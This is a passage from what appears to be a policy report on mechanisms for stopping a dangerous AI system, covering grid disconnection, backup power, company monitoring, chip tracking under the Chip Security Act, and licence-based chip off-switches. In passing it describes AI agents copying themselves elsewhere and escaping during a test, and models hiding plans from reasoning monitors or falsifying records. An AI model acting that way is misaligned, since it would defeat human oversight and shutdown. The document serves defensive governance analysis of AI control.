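The paper identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer, let alone one whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but perhaps not before the AI agent had copied itself elsewhere.

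Backup power is the main technical problem with cutting grid power to stop AI systems. In two recent events that the paper cites, it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, as it is designed to do. Large data centres also have spare generators. To stop the computers, someone would have to switch off the generators and batteries too, which in practice means getting the operator's cooperation or sending people to the site.

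Some data centres will not depend on the grid. By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at American data centres, with a capacity of over 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026). Only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction, and some sites plan to connect to the grid later. Developers are building the plants because a grid connection can take up to a decade, but they will also make it harder to shut a site down from outside.

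### Texas and the federal emergency orders

Texas has already given utilities a way to disconnect large data centres. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new customers that draw at least 75 megawatts to have equipment that lets utilities cut their supply when an electricity shortage in the state makes compulsory power cuts necessary.

The equipment could also cut grid power to a dangerous AI system, but the law's trigger is an electricity shortage. Using the equipment to stop an AI system would be mission creep, and the data centre could challenge that use in court. The Texas law is more useful as a model for legislation, because it makes the equipment a condition of a new grid connection. A state could also make connection conditional on a tested way to shut down the servers and generators. Including this from the start would probably cost much less than adding it later.

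The federal government has also been moving data centres off the grid, though for the opposite purpose. Under emergency orders in 2026, the Energy Department let grid operators have data centres run on their own generators when electricity was short. During a heatwave in early July, the department told East Coast data centres to do this so that homes could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

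These orders are useful practice in contacting data-centre operators quickly, which any shutdown would require. But each order succeeds only if the computers keep running, so operators also get practice in running without grid power. An agency planning an AI shutdown would need a separate drill in which the generators stay off.

### What companies are building

Companies can act sooner than any official. Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers and has no single plug, despite President Trump's suggestion that there will always be "a little gear" for stopping a robot. Companies are therefore experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents involved and shut down the computing resources those agents need.

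OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident, and the new system includes an AI monitor that examines the reasoning its models write out as they work. The company says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a circuit-breaker would suit an incident like July's, in which agents can do damage faster than staff can meet.

An automatic shutdown works only if its monitor detects the problem. The monitor might miss a model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning, or an agent that could falsify its own records. Independent records of network traffic would help, because an agent has to send data to reach another company's servers, whatever its written reasoning contains.

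False alarms will probably determine how widely companies use these systems. Stopping a commercial model by mistake would cut off paying customers, so a company has a reason to make that trigger less sensitive. A mistaken shutdown during an internal test would do little more than delay researchers. Companies could therefore use a very sensitive trigger for internal tests, the setting in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

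## Slowdown features inside AI chip-tracking and provenance software

A shutdown law depends on somebody carrying out the order. Engineers could instead build a feature into AI chips that lets an outsider slow or stop them even if their owner refuses to cooperate. As far as public documents show, no commercial provenance product contains such a feature, and it exists only in research designs. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, offers software that reports where its chips are, and the US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips.

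Provenance tools for photographs are even further from a slowdown feature, since a camera with a revoked C2PA certificate still takes pictures.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its software in 2025 and described it as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor their chips' use, settings and errors. A small program on the computer that houses the chips sends readings to an online dashboard, where the owner can spot overheating or a spike in power use. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free, and Nvidia decided to publish the program's source code so that outsiders could audit it.

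The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in signals between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites a Reuters report, says this is about as accurate as guessing a location from an internet address. That is usually enough to identify a country but not a building. According to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, the service can also check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with a chip, although at launch this worked only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

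Fleet Intelligence reads data from a chip but can't control it. Converge Digest reported Nvidia's assurances that the service had no kill switch or backdoor and could not change a chip's settings.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. That is far from complete coverage, since Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service alone. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national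 security*.

### The Chip Security Act

Smuggling is also the reason for the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the same month, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records the vote as 42 to 0.

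By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed on 3 December. The final wording could still differ from the version Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June as an amendment to the House's defence bill.

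That version, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. Inspectors could visit the data centre, a trustworthy American company could certify that it still had all its chips, or the check could use signals to locate the chip, so the mechanism need not be software in the chip. The Act would not direct Commerce to require changes to hardware, and its rules would not apply to chips inside the United States.

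The Act's clause on kill switches says that nothing in the Act may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area.) The clause does not ban kill switches, although *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The list containing this clause also preserves Commerce's other powers under export control law, which it used against Anthropic in June.

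The Act might even give Commerce a way to require a slowdown feature. Within two years, Commerce would have to study possible enhancements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and it could then make some of them compulsory. An official who wanted a slowdown feature could argue that the clause only keeps the Act itself from requiring one and leaves Commerce free to do so. Nvidia could reply that Congress named kill switches because it did not want them. Nvidia would probably have the better argument, especially since lawmakers seem to have removed the idea from an earlier draft. That draft told Commerce to assess mechanisms that could degrade a chip's performance or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Congress could still settle the question by writing that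 Commerce "may not require" such mechanisms under any law.

### How location verification works

A signal-based check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A typical design has five steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in private key and sends back the signature.
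3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
5. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must lie where all of their circles overlap.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a company says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. (Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than light in fibre, so a cautious server would use 900 kilometres, which still rules out Beijing.)

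Congestion, indirect cables and slow signing can only make a chip seem further away than it is. An honest owner may therefore fail the test because of a bad connection, but a smuggler can't pass it by delaying signals. A smuggler could pass by extracting the private key and using it on a computer in Kuala Lumpur, so the test's reliability depends on how well the chip protects its key.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. The server would detect that the chip had stopped responding but could not locate it. Huizenga's text would let Commerce require companies to report chips whose location they still could not confirm after a reasonable time for repairs.

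### How the same system could carry a limit

A chip-tracking system already has much of what a slowdown feature needs. It has a list of chips and their keys, attestation to show what software each chip is running, and often a channel for delivering new software.

To add a speed limit, the manufacturer would first send out new firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, that enforces signed limits. In an emergency, whoever held the authorised private key would sign a message naming the chips, the maximum speed and the end date. Each chip would check that the message was genuine and new, lower its top speed, and send back signed confirmation that the limit was in force.

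Owners of data-centre chips can already cap their speed and power use. A slowdown feature would go further by letting an outsider set a cap that the owner could not remove. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program, as the company describes it, could not impose such a cap, because it runs on the owner's computer and only sends reports. An enforceable cap would have to be built into the chip's firmware or circuits.

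A signed message could also limit the size of a cluster, the group of chips that work together on one job. Each chip's firmware could block fast connections to more than a set number of other chips. This would interrupt the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, but leave smaller jobs, such as answering customers' questions, mostly unaffected. An operator might get around the limit by sending the data through ordinary network equipment and accepting slower training, so outsiders would need to check how operators had connected their machines.

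### Stop commands and renewed licences

A chip that waits for a stop command runs normally until the command arrives. This design fails open, so a fault at the issuing office does not interrupt users. However, anyone who wants the chip to keep running can block the command. The same weakness led browser makers to give up on online revocation checks.

A chip that needs a renewed licence fails closed, meaning it stops when the licence runs out. Nobody has to send it a signal, so the method works even on a stolen chip in a shielded room. Petrie (2025) chose this approach in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a hidden chip that has no internet connection.

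Petrie's design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a minor but essential task, such as routing data. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance of operations. Each operation uses one unit, and when none are left the block stops doing its task, which spoils the chip's calculations.

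An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie mainly wanted to defeat a secret, privately funded project of about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A national government is a harder opponent. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or only 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip.

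The allowance counts operations instead of days. This makes it easy to slow a chip down, because an issuer that grants half as many operations a day halves the chip's average speed. It also means an owner who expects a stop could leave chips idle and save their allowance for later, so the issuer would need to limit how much a chip could hold.

Allowances also return to zero whenever a chip loses power, so if a data centre had a power cut while the licence server was down, its chips could not restart.

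The paper analyzes many possible attacks but reports no tests on a working chip. Even if Nvidia adopted the design now, producing the new chips would take years, and replacing the old ones would take years more. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version that could use chips' existing security hardware. That would be the quickest way to get an off-switch, but one skilled physical attack might defeat it.

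### How many chips an order would reach

The figures in this example and the two that follow are illustrative. Suppose owners have enrolled 80 percent of chips in a tracking system, 95 percent of those are online when a slowdown order arrives, and 90 percent of the online chips run firmware that implements it. The order slows 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 of the chips, or about 68 percent. If it halves their speed, total computing power falls by about 34 percent.

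To cover 90 percent of chips, every stage would need to reach about 96.5 percent. Licences that must be renewed would help a little, because offline chips would also stop once their licences expired. If 90 percent of the offline chips also had compliant firmware, coverage would rise to 72 percent (0.80 × 0.90).

Smugglers, and owners who expect a slowdown, have the strongest reasons to leave their chips unenrolled or install altered firmware. The order would therefore mostly reach owners who might have obeyed a letter from the government anyway.

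### How long a licence should last

With a 30-day licence, an official who stops issuing renewals waits 15 days on average for a chip to stop. With a 24-hour licence, the average wait is 12 hours. But if the licence server fails for a full day, every chip on a 24-hour licence stops. The table's figures hold if each chip renews only when its licence runs out and renewals are spread evenly over time.

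| Licence length | Average wait for a stop | Longest wait | Chips stopped by a one-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 100% |

Early renewal is one way to ease this trade-off. If chips renewed a 24-hour licence every 12 hours, they would always have at least 12 hours left, so an outage shorter than 12 hours would stop none of them. But the average wait for a deliberate stop would rise to 18 hours, and a full-day outage would still stop the whole fleet.

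Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency ways to deliver new ones, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. These would help after a cable fault, but carrying storage devices to thousands of sites would be slow. An attacker could also cause an outage by flooding the licence server with traffic for longer than the licences last.

### What a false activation would cost

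Fleet Intelligence now covers about 100,000 chips. If a false activation left them all idle for a day, and each normally rented for $3 an hour, the lost use would be worth about 100,000 × 24 × $3, or $7.2 million. A mistaken order that halved their speed for a day would cost about half as much.

One such mistake every ten years would cost an average of $7.20 per chip per year, compared with yearly rent of about $26,000. But the chips would all stop on the same day, so customers would struggle to find replacements. The estimate also leaves out the harm to anyone who depended on the chips, which could be far greater than the rent if a hospital were using them.

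### Whether to build on commercial tracking software

The main reason to use commercial tracking software is that people maintain tools they use every day. If a key expires or a server breaks, a location check fails and somebody notices within hours. The list of chips stays fairly current because customers want the dashboard and auditors want the records. The gasoline coupons that rotted in an Army depot had no such users. A government that built its own network for emergencies would have to fund this upkeep every year, and could easily stop.

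Daily use tests the tracking function but not the slowdown function. A location check shows that a chip can answer and sign a message, but not that the firmware would slow the chip, that officials could agree on an order, or that the chip would return to normal afterwards. At the hypothetical fault rate from the generator example, a slowdown function left untested for ten years would be broken for about 37 percent of that time on average, and the tracking dashboard could show no fault throughout.

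Buyers also have Nvidia's promise that its chips contain no kill switches. If an update added one to chips they already owned, they would have good reason to refuse later updates, including security fixes. Starting with a new generation of chips would be fairer, because buyers could learn about the limit before they paid.

Foreign customers might still leave, because they have just seen a US order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models within hours, and a limit controlled from Washington would expose their own data centres to the same risk. Huizenga's text addresses the risk of losing customers even for tracking. It would require Commerce to assess foreign competitors' chips every year and allow it to waive the rules, under strict conditions, if they became an undue burden on American companies. Nobody has good evidence of how many customers would switch.

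A slowdown that relied on the tracking system would also restrict data centres abroad but not those in the United States. The Act would not apply to chips in the United States, and Nvidia's new requirement is for neoclouds abroad. American AI companies, including those whose employees signed the July letter, could therefore keep training at full speed at home. Foreign governments would be unlikely to accept this as a neutral safety measure.

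### Industry, security and governance positions

The chip industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible. His account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review, but its decision later in March to require location software abroad suggests that Foster was right about basic tracking.

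Some industry groups also fear that tracking would put off foreign buyers, but a group of companies that wrote in support of the Act firmly disagreed. Supporters argue that tracking would make it safer to sell chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would also consider whether it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. But these arguments are about tracking, and a buyer who would accept a location check might still reject a speed limit.

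China's government opposes a set of American chip controls that includes the Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its objections in July, when senators were preparing to add three chip bills to the defence package.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the required mechanisms could introduce new weaknesses into chips. The worry is reasonable for any new code that handles keys and outside messages. A limit would be more dangerous than tracking, because an intruder who controlled it could stop chips rather than just learn where they were. The Greek wiretapping case shows the risk of building in a powerful function and trusting the official controls to protect it. Even Petrie's design has a security drawback, because each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and operators of data centres without internet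 connections may worry that these could conceal stolen data.

Advocates of stronger AI governance are divided too. Petrie sees an off-switch as a way to respond if AI risks change quickly, for example if a common training method turns out to produce systems that seek power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants location checks but says it opposes kill switches as much as Nvidia does. Senator Elizabeth Warren supports the Act because tags would show which country a chip went to. Many supporters of tracking have therefore never agreed to a slowdown feature. Adding one quietly would be mission creep and could lead them to stop supporting the tracking system.

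### Drills, split keys, public logs and expiry

If a legislature approved a slowdown feature, it should require regular drills on a small share of chips. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, halving the speed of 1,000 for an hour would waste $1,500 of computing at $3 per chip per hour, or $6,000 a year for four drills. The true cost could be several times higher, because one slow chip can hold up all the others in the same training run. Testers could reduce this cost by slowing whole clusters together, and they could pay the owners for the lost time.

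Testing a random sample of 1,000 chips would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one chip in 100, and would have about a 63 percent chance of revealing one that affects one in 1,000. It would not show whether the servers could handle an order to the whole fleet, so staff should test the servers separately with simulated chips. Officials should also rehearse the decision to slow the chips and the return to full speed. Each drill should use a temporary key that works only on the sampled chips, so that a mistake like Hawaii's could not spread to the rest.

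The second safeguard is split authorisation, which Petrie also recommends. Five separate bodies could each hold a key, and chips would accept only commands signed by at least three of them. The bodies might include the manufacturer, the Commerce Department, a court, an allied government and an independent auditor. If each key had a 5 percent chance of theft, independently of the others, a thief would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of getting three. But collecting signatures takes time and can end in deadlock. If each body had a 90 percent chance of answering and agreeing within an hour, the group would have about a 99 percent chance of reaching three signatures in that time, but only a 59 percent chance of reaching all five.

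Split authorisation works differently with licences, because refusing to sign is enough to stop the chips. If every renewal needed four of five signatures, any two bodies could shut down the fleet. To prevent that, the issuer could automate routine renewals and require three signatures to suspend them. But the automatic system would then hold a key that could license every chip, and a thief who copied it could keep chips running through an emergency.

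The third safeguard is a public log of every drill and activation. Each entry should appear immediately and give the legal basis, the number of chips affected, the limit imposed and the end date. Firmware could reject any command that lacked proof of a log entry, which would make secret use much harder. Publication would warn the owner of a dangerous system that a slowdown had begun, and might reveal how many chips a company has. To reduce these risks, the log could withhold owners' names and exact locations for a fixed period. However, if the firmware required a log entry, a log failure would block a genuine emergency order.

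Finally, every limit should end automatically, perhaps after 72 hours, unless the key holders sign a new order. This would force them to reconsider each limit, but it would also use up their time in a long emergency and let a determined company or AI system wait for a lapse. A chip also needs a reliable way to tell when the time is up. An owner who controlled its clock could set it forward and end the limit early, so the chip would have to get a signed time from a trusted server or count its own operations, as Petrie's blocks do.

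Under a licensing system, renewals must restart when a stop order expires, or the chips will stay off. The issuer therefore needs several backup keys in different places. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again.
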